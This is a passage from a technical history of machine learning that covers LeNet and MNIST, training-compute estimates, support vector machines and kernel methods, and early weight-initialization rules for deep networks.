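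Each convolutional layer feeds a subsampling layer, which has the same role as Fukushima's C-cells. In LeNet-5 it averages each 2-by-2 block of a feature map, multiplies the average by a learned number, adds a bias and applies the non-linear function. This halves the height and width of the map and discards the exact positions of features. Those positions vary from writer to writer, and to recognize a 7 it is enough to find the end of a horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a vertical stroke near the bottom.

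LeNet-5 then repeats the two steps with 16 filters and finishes with layers that combine the features into scores for the ten digits. It has 345,308 connections and 60,000 numbers to learn. About 48,000 of those numbers are in a single late layer, where sharing does not reduce the count.

### Reading zip codes in 1989

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained an early convolutional network on digits from real envelopes. The network had 9,760 parameters, and the training set had 7,291 images, each 16 by 16 pixels. Training took 23 passes through these images, which ran for three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation. The trained network misread 102 of 2,007 test digits, or 5.0 percent.

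The network needs about 64,000 multiply-adds to process one image, from which its training compute can be estimated:

- A multiply-add is two operations, so computing the output takes 128,000 FLOP.
- Working out the gradients takes about twice as much again, which brings the total to 384,000 FLOP per image.
- In 23 passes through 7,291 images, the network processes 167,693 images.
- 384,000 × 167,693 is about 6 × 10^10 FLOP.

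Spread over three days, this is about 250,000 FLOP per second. The early-1990s workstation assumed earlier, at 10 million FLOP per second, would have finished in under two hours. The Sun was older, and the estimate leaves out the time it spent moving data and running the group's simulation software.

In a follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) removed unneeded weights from the design and rearranged it, leaving 2,578 numbers to learn, about a quarter as many as before. They also added printed digits to the data. The new network misread 3.4 percent of the combined test set. All the mistakes were on handwritten digits, so the error rate on those alone was about 4.6 percent, slightly lower than before.

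Le Cun and colleagues traced about half of these mistakes to the earlier step that cut the zip code into digits, and another quarter to wrong labels, rather than to the network. The finished network ran on a signal-processing board in an ordinary PC and classified more than 30 digits per second.

### MNIST and the 1998 comparison

The zip-code collection soon proved too small. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a 1995 paper by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, reported that the team became "starved for training data" as its networks improved. The test set was also too small. A method with a 3 percent error rate made only 60 mistakes on it, so chance could easily change the ranking of two methods.

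The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then released a much larger collection for a competition. Many entrants had error rates below 1 percent on digits held back from the training data but did far worse on the official test. Census workers had written the training digits, while the test digits came from high-school students, whose writing was much harder to read. The Bell Labs group mixed the two sources and split the students between the training and test sets, so that no student's handwriting appeared in both. The result, called MNIST for "modified NIST", has 60,000 training images, and the group used 10,000 others for testing.

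LeCun and colleagues reported these results on MNIST in 1998:

| Method | Numbers to learn | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (one layer of weights) | 7,850 | 12% |
| Nearest neighbour | none, but it stores all 60,000 images | 5.0% |
| Fully connected network, one hidden layer of 300 units | about 239,000 | 4.7% |
| LeNet-1 | about 2,600 | 1.7% |
| LeNet-4 | about 17,000 | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5 | 60,000 | 0.95% |
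| LeNet-5, with distorted training images added | 60,000 | 0.8% |

The nearest-neighbour method finds the stored images most similar to a new one and copies their labels. LeNet-1 is similar in design to the second network of 1989. It made about a third as many mistakes as the fully connected network, with about a hundredth of the weights and less than half the arithmetic per image. Enlarging the fully connected network's hidden layer from 300 to 1,000 units lowered its error only to 4.5 percent.

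For the last row of the table, the group randomly shifted, stretched, squeezed and slanted the training images to make 540,000 extra examples. They kept the length of training the same, so the network processed each image only about twice.

LeCun and colleagues put the uncertainty in these figures at about 0.1 percentage points. A committee of three LeNet-4 networks had the lowest error rate, 0.7 percent, but this is too close to LeNet-5's 0.8 percent to show which was better. Support vector machines had error rates between 0.8 and 1.4 percent. The group estimated that people misread 0.2 percent. All the measured error rates may be slightly too low, because the group used results on the test images to decide how large to make LeNet-4 and LeNet-5.

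LeNet's lead over its rivals also depended on how the group prepared the images. When a program first straightened slanted digits, the fully connected network's error fell from 4.7 to 1.6 percent, and nearest neighbour's fell from 5.0 to 2.4 percent. Much of LeNet's advantage on the unstraightened images therefore came from learning to handle variation that a short, hand-coded step could remove. This supports the group's main argument that learning could replace steps designed by hand, but it makes the improvement in accuracy look smaller.

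Martin and Pittman reported in 1989 that with a large training set, a network's layout and capacity had "surprisingly little effect" on how well it read new examples. They had trained networks on digits from bank checks and on hand-printed letters. But they measured layout and capacity by the number of connections, which weight sharing leaves unchanged. Their error rates were 4 to 5 percent, close to that of the fully connected network on MNIST, so their result doesn't rule out the gains that shared weights later brought.

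### Three days of training, in 1989 and in 1998

Training LeNet-5 took 20 passes through the 60,000 images, which lasted two to three days on one 200-megahertz R10000 processor in a Silicon Graphics Origin 2000 server. By the rule of six FLOP per connection for each image presentation, the run took 6 × 345,308 connections × 1.2 million presentations, or about 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP.

| Network | Images processed in training | Training compute | Time and machine |
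|---|---|---|---|
| First zip-code network, 1989 | 168,000 | 6 × 10^10 FLOP | 3 days, Sun-4/260 |
| Second zip-code network, 1989 | 295,000 | 2 × 10^11 FLOP | 3 days, SPARCstation 1 |
| LeNet-5, 1998 | 1,200,000 | 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP | 2–3 days, Origin 2000 |

Training compute rose about 40-fold in nine years, while training time stayed about the same. The group enlarged its networks as its computers got faster and its collections of digits grew. By their own accounts, they did not consider a network as complex as LeNet-5 in 1989, because they had too little data and training would have taken too long. The 1998 paper says training would have taken several weeks in 1989, but in 1995 LeCun and colleagues had said several months. At the speed of the 1989 run, LeNet-5 would have taken nearly four months to train, so the earlier estimate is probably closer.

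But the group tried larger designs even though they took weeks to train. On the Sparc 10 workstation used as the standard for their 1995 timings, LeNet-1 took three days to train, LeNet-4 took 14 and LeNet-5 took 20. One such machine could have completed about 18 runs of LeNet-5 in a year. The group says it arrived at LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 through a series of experiments, so computing power must have limited how many alternatives they could test.

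Shared weights could be developed without a search for the right network size. Fukushima had simulated them on a computer by 1980, and the first zip-code network worked well at a scale that one workstation could handle. Finding the right size and lowering the error from 5 percent to less than 1 required more computing.

### Reading checks

A program that reads checks has to find the amount among the other numbers on the check and split it into characters, which often touch or break apart. LeCun and colleagues' program delays these decisions. It marks several places where the amount might be and cuts each one into pieces of ink in many alternative ways. LeNet-5 then scores how well each piece fits each of 95 printable characters and a "rubbish" category for badly cut pieces. Grammar rules remove any string that is not a valid amount, and the program chooses the remaining reading with the best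 total score.

Cutting the ink this way leaves characters of uneven size and position. The group estimated that LeNet-5 could still read characters that varied in size by up to a factor of two, were off-centre by half their height, or were tilted by up to 30 degrees. MNIST digits are already centred and scaled, so results on them barely reflect this tolerance.

An automatic check reader was worth buying for a bank if it could read half the checks with an error rate below 1 percent and pass the rest to human operators. On 646 machine-printed business checks, the Bell Labs system read 82 percent correctly, got 1 percent wrong and passed on 17 percent. The system it replaced had read 68 percent correctly and also got 1 percent wrong. LeCun and colleagues credit the improvement to a larger network trained on more data, better use of the grammar, and a design that was easier to adjust. They do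 not say how much each contributed, so the result does not measure the network alone.

Companies that assemble banking equipment tested the system against its commercial rivals in 1995 and found it better. The introduction to the 1998 paper says the system read millions of checks per month in NCR's machines, but the abstract, results and conclusion all say millions per day. The daily figure is probably the intended one. Both figures come from the system's developers.

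Neural networks were much faster than methods such as nearest neighbour, which compare each new image with stored examples. On the Sparc 10, LeNet-5 took 0.04 seconds to recognize a character, while nearest neighbour took one second. LeNet-5 also needed only about a quarter of a megabyte of memory, while the stored images needed at least 12 megabytes. Training took weeks on the same machine, but the developer had to do it only once.

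### Elastic distortions

LeNet-5's results improved with more training images, even artificial ones. In 2003, Simard and colleagues at Microsoft built on this by making artificial images that imitated the way handwriting varies. They reasoned that small, uncontrolled movements of the hand muscles put smooth bends in a stroke, and that shifting or slanting the whole image cannot reproduce these bends.

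To make an elastic distortion, the program gives every pixel a random horizontal and vertical displacement between −1 and +1. It then smooths these displacements with a bell-shaped average so that neighbouring pixels move together. Too little smoothing breaks the digit up into noise, and too much slides the whole image in one direction. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 pixels worked best. Smoothing makes the displacements small, so the program multiplies them by a constant, and the best value was 34.

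A displaced location usually falls between pixels, so the program blends the four nearest ones. Suppose a pixel takes its new value from a point 1.75 pixels to its right and half a pixel below it. If the point's two upper neighbours have brightness 3 and 7, the value three-quarters of the way between them is 6. If the two lower ones have 5 and 9, the corresponding value is 8. The pixel's new brightness is halfway between 6 and 8, which is 7.

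| Training images | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1.6% | not reported |
| With simple distortions (shifting, slanting, scaling) | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| With elastic distortions | 0.7% | 0.4% |

The convolutional network's 0.4 percent error was the lowest reported on MNIST, as far as the Microsoft team knew, and half that of LeNet-5. The 2003 network had two convolutional layers, with 5 and 50 filters, followed by 100 hidden units. Its roughly 306,000 connections were slightly fewer than LeNet-5's, so size does not explain the improvement. Elastic distortions account for half of it, from 0.6 to 0.4 percent. The other half, from 0.8 to 0.6 percent, came from other changes, probably including longer training and a different measure of error.

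The fully connected network improved even more. Without distortions, its error rate was 1.6 percent, compared with about 4.5 percent for similar networks in 1998, so the earlier comparison had made convolution look better than it was. Simard and his co-authors thought the improvement might be partly due to faster hardware, which allowed hundreds of passes through the training data.

These figures suggest that convolution's compute-equivalent gain was very roughly 50-fold. LeNet-1 reached 1.7 percent error with about 100,000 multiply-adds per image and at most 20 passes, or about 7 × 10^11 FLOP. The fully connected network of 2003 reached almost the same error but took 2 × 10^11 FLOP per pass, so 200 passes would take 4 × 10^13 FLOP, more than 50 times as much. The true gain could be well above or below this, because the figure of 200 passes is a guess and the two networks used different measures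 of error.

### Why photographs were harder

Digits are unusually easy images to recognize. Le Cun and colleagues chose them in 1989 partly because the pixels start out black or white, the digit usually stands out clearly from the background, and there are only ten categories. In a photograph, the object may be partly hidden, seen from any angle and lit from any side, and it could be any of thousands of things.

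Computing power was one limit on using these networks for photographs. A photograph 224 pixels square, a common size in later work, has 49 times as many pixels as LeNet-5's input. If the number of connections rose in the same proportion, training on 60,000 such images would have taken three to five months on the 1998 processor, and longer in colour. A network for photographs would also need many more filters, since LeNet-5 had only six in its first convolutional layer and sixteen in its second, numbers chosen for pen strokes.

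Data was just as scarce. The Bell Labs group ran short of labelled digits even though the Postal Service and NIST had collected them for their own purposes, and no comparable collection of photographs existed. AlexNet, the network that changed the field's opinion in 2012, was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, 20 times the number of images in MNIST's training set. Distorting a smaller set of photographs could not make up the difference, because bending a picture of a dog does not show the dog from behind or in a different light.

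The limits on data and computing reinforced each other. A bigger network needs more examples to avoid memorizing them, and training on more examples takes more computing. Researchers would have had too few photographs even with a faster computer, and training on a large collection would have taken years on the computers they had.

Writing the software was a smaller obstacle, though it kept many people from trying convolutional networks. The Bell Labs group wrote its networks in its own dialect of the programming language Lisp, and other groups had to build their own tools. Simard and colleagues argued that convolutional networks were unpopular among engineers because they were hard to program. Units near the edge of an image have fewer outgoing connections than those in the middle, which complicates the code for backpropagation. Bugs were also hard to notice, because a network with a bug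 often still learned reasonably well.

The Microsoft team solved both problems with simple methods. Every unit in a convolutional layer has the same number of incoming connections, so they reorganized the calculation so that each unit sent its gradient through those connections to the layer below. This slowed the whole program by less than 20 percent. To catch bugs, they changed each input and weight slightly and checked that the output changed by the amount backpropagation predicted. Both methods would have worked on 1990s hardware, so researchers could have removed this obstacle years earlier, but they would still have had too few labelled photographs and too little computing power to learn from them.

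## Why did kernel methods displace neural networks, and what did they contribute?

While LeCun's group was training convolutional networks at Bell Labs, Vladimir Vapnik and others there were developing a rival, the support vector machine. It matched LeNet-4's accuracy on handwritten digits with very little tuning and without any information about which pixels are neighbours.

### The widest margin

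A support vector machine sorts examples into two classes. Suppose each example is a point on a plane with a label y, which is +1 or −1, and a straight line can separate the two classes. Usually many lines can, but one that passes very close to a point would misclassify a new example that differed only slightly from that point. The support vector machine therefore chooses the line that stays as far as possible from the nearest points on both sides.

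The line is the set of points where w·x + b = 0. Here w·x is an inner product, w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, and b is a constant. The program scales w and b so that the nearest points give exactly +1 or −1. Every example then satisfies

y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1,

and the nearest points lie at a distance of 1/|w| from the line. Finding the widest margin therefore means finding the smallest |w|² that satisfies this condition for every example. The same formulas work with 784 pixels instead of two coordinates, although the line becomes a flat surface in 784 dimensions.

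The training examples that lie on the edge of the margin are called support vectors. They alone determine the line, so removing any other example does not change it.

Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, required the line to separate the training examples without error. A single mislabelled digit could then drag the boundary a long way, so they removed meaningless images from the training set. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, introduced a soft margin, which tolerates some violations at a price. In its usual form, the program minimizes

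½|w|² + C Σ_i ξ_i, subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0.

Each ξ_i measures how far example i falls short of the margin, and C sets how heavily these shortfalls are penalized. A large C gives fewer training errors and a narrower margin. Cortes and Vapnik penalized the size of the shortfalls rather than the number of errors because minimizing the number of errors is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for every case.

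### Replacing inner products with a kernel

The best w is always a weighted sum of training examples, w = Σ_i α_i y_i x_i, in which α_i is zero for every example that is not a support vector. Substituting this sum gives the dual problem, in which the program chooses the α_i instead of w:

maximize Σ_i α_i − ½ Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j y_i y_j (x_i·x_j), with 0 ≤ α_i ≤ C and Σ_i α_i y_i = 0.

The examples now appear only in inner products with one another. The machine classifies a new point x by the sign of f(x) = Σ_i α_i y_i (x_i·x) + b, in which the examples appear only in inner products with x.

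This matters when no straight line can separate the classes. One remedy is to compute extra features, such as products of pixels, and look for a flat boundary in the larger space. But the number of features quickly becomes unmanageable. Cortes and Vapnik note that polynomials of degree 4 or 5 on 200 inputs may need a billion of them. Because the dual uses only inner products, Boser and colleagues could avoid computing the features by replacing x_i·x_j with a kernel K(x_i, x_j), which gives the inner product in the larger space directly.

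The quadratic kernel is K(u, v) = (u·v + 1)². For points u and v on a plane, it expands to the inner product of their feature vectors, where a point (x_1, x_2) has the six features 1, √2x_1, √2x_2, x_1², x_2² and √2x_1x_2.

Suppose (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to class +1, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) belong to class −1. No straight line separates them. The kernel of each point with itself is (2 + 1)² = 9. The inner product of two different points is either 0 or −2, and in both cases the kernel is 1. By symmetry all four α_i have the same value, a, and the quantity to maximize becomes 4a − 16a². Its maximum is at a = 1/8, with b = 0. The result simplifies to

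f(x) = x_1x_2,

so a point belongs to class +1 when its coordinates have the same sign. For the new point (2, 0.5), the kernels with the two positive examples are 12.25 and 2.25, and with the two negative ones 6.25 and 0.25. The machine computes (12.25 + 2.25 − 6.25 − 0.25)/8 = 1, which is the product of 2 and 0.5, without ever working out the six features.

Other kernels give other boundaries. The Gaussian kernel, which falls off with the distance between two points, corresponds to an infinite list of features.

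### Why researchers liked them

The dual problem solved to train a support vector machine has no local minima. Boser and colleagues stress that the solution therefore doesn't depend on starting conditions, whereas a neural network's depends on its random initial weights. Support vector machines also required fewer choices. The user had to choose a kernel and C, while for LeNet-5, LeCun and colleagues had to choose the number and size of the layers and then lower the learning rate through five hand-picked values during training.

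Support vector machines required fewer design choices than neural networks, so they needed fewer trial runs and less compute for experiments. A Bell Labs comparison of digit readers lasted two weeks, which gave Cortes and Vapnik only enough time to build one type of classifier. They chose a fourth-degree polynomial based on their experience with zip codes. Its error rate on the 60,000-image collection was 1.1 percent, the same as that of LeNet-4, a neural network designed through a series of experiments.

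The choice of kernel made little difference on the zip-code digits. Raising the polynomial degree from 2 to 7 increased the number of features from about 33,000 to more than ten trillion, but the error stayed between 4.2 and 4.7 percent. LeNet-1 had an error of 5.1 percent on this collection, which is at most 18 more mistakes on 2,000 test images. The difference is small, and Cortes and Vapnik had centred, straightened and smoothed the images first, so it is weak evidence that their method was better. The stable error across degrees is stronger evidence that a huge feature space need not lead to overfitting, even with only 7,300 training examples.

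Vapnik's theory offered an explanation for why support vector machines could generalize well with so many features. Removing a training example that is not a support vector and retraining leaves the boundary unchanged, so the machine still classifies that example correctly. If each example is left out in turn, only support vectors can be misclassified, so the error rate is at most the number of support vectors divided by the number of examples. On average over training sets, the same ratio limits the error on new examples, however many features the kernel implies.

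The guarantee was loose in practice. The classifier that picked out 9s from the 60,000 images had 2,765 support vectors, which gives a limit of 4.6 percent, but it misclassified only 0.63 percent of the test images. Neural networks had no comparable guarantee, though. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues still called it "somewhat of a mystery" that large fully connected networks made so few errors on new images.

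### Accuracy and cost on MNIST

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Standard support vector machine | 1.4% |
| Support vector machine, fourth-degree polynomial (1995) | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5, original images | 0.95% |
| Support vector machine with virtual examples | 0.8% |
| LeNet-5, with distorted images | 0.8% |
| Support vector machine, one-pixel shifts (2002) | 0.68% |
| Support vector machine, two-pixel shifts, straightened images (2002) | 0.56% |
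| Convolutional network, elastic distortions (2003) | 0.4% |

LeCun, Cortes and Burges credit both 2002 results to DeCoste and Schölkopf in *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*. They also list the 1.1 percent result as using straightened images, but Cortes and Vapnik say they did no preprocessing. The difference could matter, given how much straightening helped other methods.

Burges, Schölkopf and their colleagues came up with the virtual examples. The program trains a support vector machine, makes shifted copies of its support vectors and trains again on the originals and the copies. Shifting only the support vectors keeps the second training set small. The machine learns from the copies that a small shift doesn't change which digit an image shows, which a convolutional network gets from its shared weights. Much of the gap between the 1.4 and 0.56 percent error rates therefore came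 from knowledge about images that people had added.

In the 1995 comparison by LeCun and colleagues, the soft-margin machine took 10 days to train, compared with 14 for LeNet-4 and 20 for LeNet-5. But it took 2 seconds to recognize a character, about 50 times as long as LeNet-5, and used 11 megabytes of memory.

Recognition was slow because the machine compares each new image with every support vector. The ten classifiers built by Cortes and Vapnik had 18,162 support vectors in total. At 784 pixels each, they required 14 million multiply-adds per character, roughly 40 times as many as LeNet-5. The number of support vectors also tends to rise with the number of training examples, whereas LeNet-5 does the same arithmetic per image regardless of how much data it was trained on. LeCun and colleagues predicted in 1995 and again in 1998 that the networks' advantage would grow with the size of the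 databases. But Burges found a way to replace the support vectors with a much smaller set, which reduced the computation to 650,000 multiply-adds with an error rate of 1.1 percent.

### Making kernels affordable

Training had a similar problem, because the dual uses a kernel value for every pair of examples. For 60,000 images that is 3.6 billion values, or about 29 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Platt (1998), in *Sequential Minimal Optimization*, notes that the matrix of these values outgrows 128 megabytes of memory at 4,000 examples. The standard method then, chunking, worked on part of the data at a time and discarded examples whose α was zero, but it still had to solve a large optimization problem at every step.

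John Platt, who worked at Microsoft, reduced each step to the smallest possible size. His program changes only two of the α_i at once. It can't change just one, because that would break the condition Σ_i α_i y_i = 0. For two examples the best change has an exact formula:

new α_2 = α_2 + y_2(E_1 − E_2) / (K_11 + K_22 − 2K_12),

where E_i = f(x_i) − y_i is the current error on example i and K_12 is the kernel of the two examples. The program trims the result if either value would leave the range from 0 to C, and adjusts α_1 to keep the balance. In the four-point example, start with every α at zero and take (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their errors are −1 and +1 and the divisor is 9 + 9 − 2 = 16, so both α values go straight to 1/8. A second step does the same for the other two points, and training is finished.

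Real problems take many more steps, but each is quick and the program never has to store the matrix. The speedup over chunking varied widely. In *Using Analytic QP and Sparseness to Speed Training of Support Vector Machines*, Platt reports that training the classifier for the digit 8 took 5.4 hours on a 266-megahertz Pentium II and was only 1.7 times faster than chunking. On census records with a linear kernel, the new program took 14 seconds and chunking took nearly six hours, a 1,500-fold difference. The speedup grew with the data, because doubling the number of census records multiplied the new program's time by about 3.5 and chunking's by more than 8. With a Gaussian kernel, doubling the records still meant about four times as much work.

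Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), gave up the exact kernel to escape this growth. For a Gaussian kernel, their method draws a random direction ω from a bell-shaped distribution and a random offset c between 0 and 2π, and computes the feature

z(x) = √2 cos(ω·x + c).

The product z(x)z(y), averaged over many random draws, equals the kernel of x and y. A fast linear method using D such features per example can therefore approximate the kernel machine. The table of features has D columns instead of one for every example, so with 500 features the table for MNIST would take up 240 megabytes instead of 29 gigabytes. The typical error in the approximated kernel shrinks in proportion to 1/√D, so halving it takes four times as many features.

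Rahimi and Recht also tried features based on random grids, which record the cell each example falls into. On 522,000 records of forest land, these matched an exact support vector machine's 2.2 percent error in 25 minutes instead of 44 hours. That is a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 100, if the two programs ran on similar machines. The choice of features mattered a great deal, since the cosine features took 71 minutes and had an error of 11.6 percent. Prediction with kernel methods still required a lot of computation on large problems, and Le, Sarlós and Smola later sped up the random projections by using matrices that are quick to multiply.

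Random features are also a kind of neural network. They form a hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the output weights. Cortes and Vapnik describe Frank Rosenblatt's networks of the early 1960s in much the same way.

### Gaussian processes, boosting and forests

Gaussian processes use a kernel to predict a quantity and estimate how uncertain the prediction is. The kernel sets how strongly the values at two points should resemble each other before any data arrive. If K is the kernel matrix of the training examples, k the list of kernel values between a new point and those examples, y the observed values, σ² the noise variance and I the identity matrix, the prediction is kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y. A related formula gives a variance that grows as the new point moves away from the data. Solving this exactly for 60,000 examples takes about 7 × 10^13 FLOP,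 nearly 30 times LeNet-5's training compute, and doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. The method is still useful when observations are few and hard to obtain, such as when researchers are choosing which neural network settings to try next.

Boosting and random forests replaced neural networks on many other problems. Both usually combine decision trees, which classify an example through a series of yes-or-no questions. Boosting trains the trees one after another, giving more weight to the examples that earlier trees got wrong. A random forest trains each tree independently on a random sample of the data, with a random choice of features at each question, and combines the trees' predictions by vote. On MNIST, LeCun, Cortes and Burges list boosted trees at 1.53 percent error, well behind convolutional networks. Trees are better suited to tables of mixed data, such as customer records,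 because neighbouring columns have no spatial relationship to exploit. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues compared tree methods and neural networks on 45 such datasets, mostly with about 10,000 training examples, and found tree methods ahead even after extensive tuning of the networks. Their lead has since weakened, and in 2025 TabPFN, a Transformer trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, beat tuned boosted trees on tables with up to 10,000 rows.

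### What the kernel years added

How much computation kernel methods saved depends on what they are compared with. A fourth-degree polynomial on 784 pixels has about 16 billion terms. Using a kernel, one of Cortes and Vapnik's classifiers gave exactly the same answer with an average of about 1.4 million multiply-adds, roughly 11,000 times less computation. But nobody was running the explicit version. Compared with LeNet-4, the support vector machine saved only a few days of training and made recognition more than 60 times slower. Its larger saving was in the compute used for experiments.

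The mathematics lasted better than the machines did. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that an extremely wide neural network, trained in small steps, behaves like a kernel method. Each weight moves so little from its initial value w_0 that the network's output stays almost a linear function of the weights. Training then depends only on inner products of gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x, w_0) · ∇_w f(x′, w_0).

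The neural tangent kernel gave theorists a setting in which they could prove that gradient descent reaches a global optimum, a guarantee that networks had lacked in the 1990s. But because the kernel is fixed, the network learns no new features. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues computed the exact kernel for a convolutional network and used it to classify 77 percent of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection correctly, about 6 percentage points fewer than the trained network. The kernel therefore recovers much of what such a network can do, but like earlier kernel methods it requires a value for every pair of examples.

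### Did the field choose well?

The argument resumed in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi accepted an award for the random-features paper and told the NIPS conference that machine learning had "become alchemy", as Synced (2017) reported. Rahimi wanted more theory. LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, replied that this attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years "despite ample empirical evidence" that they worked. By LeCun's account, researchers preferred methods they could prove theorems about, like someone who looks for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

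The results from Bell Labs give LeCun some support. Convolutional networks were at least as accurate as support vector machines on MNIST throughout the 1990s, ran far faster once trained and were already reading checks for banks. The forecast that their advantage would grow with more data had been published by 1995. The bounds that made kernel methods respectable were too loose to show that these methods would be more accurate than neural networks.

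However, most researchers were not working on check reading. For someone with a few thousand examples and one workstation, a method that trained in minutes and gave the same answer every time was a sensible choice, particularly when nobody knew what structure to build into a network. Papers and graduate projects had to succeed on the data and machines available that year. Even so, Platt wrote in 1998 that only a small group used support vector machines, partly because the training programs were slow and hard to write. The method spread widely only after he and others made training faster and easier to program.

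The individual choices were mostly reasonable, but the collective decision was weaker. Reviewers and funders didn't have to pick a single winner, and keeping more groups working on neural networks would have cost little when an experiment fitted on a workstation. They had evidence that the two approaches were close at 60,000 examples, and a published reason to expect the order to change with more. A ranking at one small scale doesn't show which method will improve faster.

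## How did researchers learn to start and train deep networks?

A support vector machine has two levels of computation, first comparing an input with stored examples and then adding up the results. A neural network with one hidden layer is just as shallow. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues argued in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (2007) that shallow designs can need far more examples or weights than deep ones. Their example is parity, or whether an odd number of inputs are switched on. For d inputs, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel may need on the order of 2^d examples. A network with one hidden layer needs about d² weights, and a network with about log₂ d layers needs about d. With 16 inputs, these figures are 65,536, 256 and 16, ignoring constant factors.

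Adding layers usually made a fully connected network worse. Convolutional networks such as LeNet-5 were the main exception. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers seldom published these failures because they were negative results.

The first widely noticed remedy came in 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton's group trained the layers one at a time before training them together. Over the next seven years, researchers found that most deep networks didn't need this step if they started from suitable weights.

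### Saturated units

A logistic unit saturates when its output is stuck near 0 or 1. Its curve is almost flat there, so hardly any of the error signal gets through to the layers below.

In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each and recorded the units' outputs during training. With logistic units, the outputs of the last hidden layer quickly fell to almost 0. A network with four hidden layers began to recover after about 100 epochs, but one with five never recovered.

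Glorot and Bengio suggest that this happens because the lower layers start with random weights, so the last hidden layer at first has little useful information about the image. The output layer does better by ignoring it and learning only how common each category is. Training therefore pushes the hidden outputs towards 0, where logistic units saturate. The tanh function ranges from −1 to 1 and is steepest at 0, so outputs near 0 do not saturate tanh units. But the layers of tanh networks still saturated one after another, starting with the first, and Glorot and Bengio could not explain why.

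Signals can also fade or grow between the layers of a deep network, much as they do between time steps in a recurrent network. The deep network's starting weights determine whether signals fade or grow at the beginning of training.

### How large the first weights should be

The weights cannot all start at the same value, because the units in a layer would then receive the same updates and stay identical. The program therefore draws the starting weights at random, and the researcher must choose how widely to spread them.

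Take a unit with n incoming connections, a number called its fan-in. Its total input is z = Σ_i w_i x_i. Suppose the program draws the weights independently, with an average of zero. For two independent random numbers A and B, Fleuret, in *Parameter initialization*, gives the rule

Var(AB) = Var(A)Var(B) + Var(A)E(B)² + Var(B)E(A)²,

where Var is the variance and E the average. If A is a weight and B an input, the last term is zero because the weight averages zero. The other two terms add up to Var(w) × E(x²). The n products are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

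Var(z) = n × Var(w) × E(x²).

Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line with a slope of 1, so the unit's output is nearly equal to z. Each layer then multiplies the mean square of the signal by n × Var(w), so L layers of equal width multiply it by (n × Var(w))^L. Unless n × Var(w) is close to 1, the signal shrinks or grows exponentially with depth.

The error signal follows a similar rule as it passes backward through the network. Each unit adds up contributions from the m units it feeds (its fan-out), so the factor is m × Var(w).

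Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Efficient Backprop*, kept the forward signal constant, which requires

Var(w) = 1/fan-in.

"Efficient BackProp" assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It also assumed a tanh function scaled so that an input of 1 gives an output of 1.

Glorot and Bengio wanted to preserve the error signal as well. If a layer's fan-in and fan-out differ, no single variance keeps both factors at 1, so they proposed a compromise:

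Var(w) = 2/(fan-in + fan-out).

For a layer that connects 784 pixels to 500 units, this gives 0.00156, so the forward factor is 1.22 and the backward factor is 0.78. When all layers have the same width, the rule is identical to Le Cun's. The rule assumes a symmetric activation function with a slope of 1 at zero, and inputs small enough to stay on the nearly straight part of its curve.

Rectified units break that assumption. A rectified unit outputs max(0, z), so it passes on positive totals and replaces negative ones with 0. If z is equally likely to be positive or negative, this removes half the mean square at every layer. The online tutorial *Weight Initialization from Scratch* calculates that over 20 layers the signal's variance would fall about a million-fold. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues compensated by doubling the variance:

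Var(w) = 2/fan-in.

Like the other two rules, this one describes only the start of training. Once learning begins, the weights depend on the data and on one another, and the derivation no longer holds.

### A ten-layer example

Before 2010, researchers commonly drew each weight uniformly at random between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. A uniform distribution from −a to a has variance a²/3, so these weights have variance 1/(3n), and each layer multiplies the mean square of the signal by one third.

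Suppose a network has ten layers of 100 units, and its inputs have a typical size (the square root of the mean square) of 1. Under the old habit, weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Under the rules of 1998 and 2010, their variance is 1/100, so they lie between −0.173 and 0.173. If every unit stays on the straight part of its curve, the typical size of the signal is as follows.

| Layer | Weights within ±0.1 | Weights within ±0.173 | Weights within ±0.3 |
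|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 1 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.0041 | 1 | 243 |

Widening the range by a factor of 1.7 makes the signal in the tenth layer 243 times larger. In a network with one or two hidden layers, the same change would hardly matter, which helps explain why the old habit lasted. The values in the last column could not occur with tanh units, which would saturate near −1 and 1.

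Real units are not quite linear, so even a good choice of starting weights loses some of the signal. Glorot and Bengio found that each layer passed on about 80 percent of the variance with their rule and 50 percent with the older method. At those rates, ten layers would leave about 11 percent and 0.1 percent of the variance.

They were surprised to find that with the old starting weights, the weight gradients were about the same size in every layer, even though the error signal shrank on its way down. A weight's gradient is the error signal above it multiplied by the signal coming in from below. The error signal is weaker in lower layers, but the incoming signal is stronger there, so their product stays about the same. As training went on, the gradients became less equal across layers, especially with the old starting weights. Unequal gradients make it hard to find one learning rate that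 suits every layer.

### Training one layer at a time

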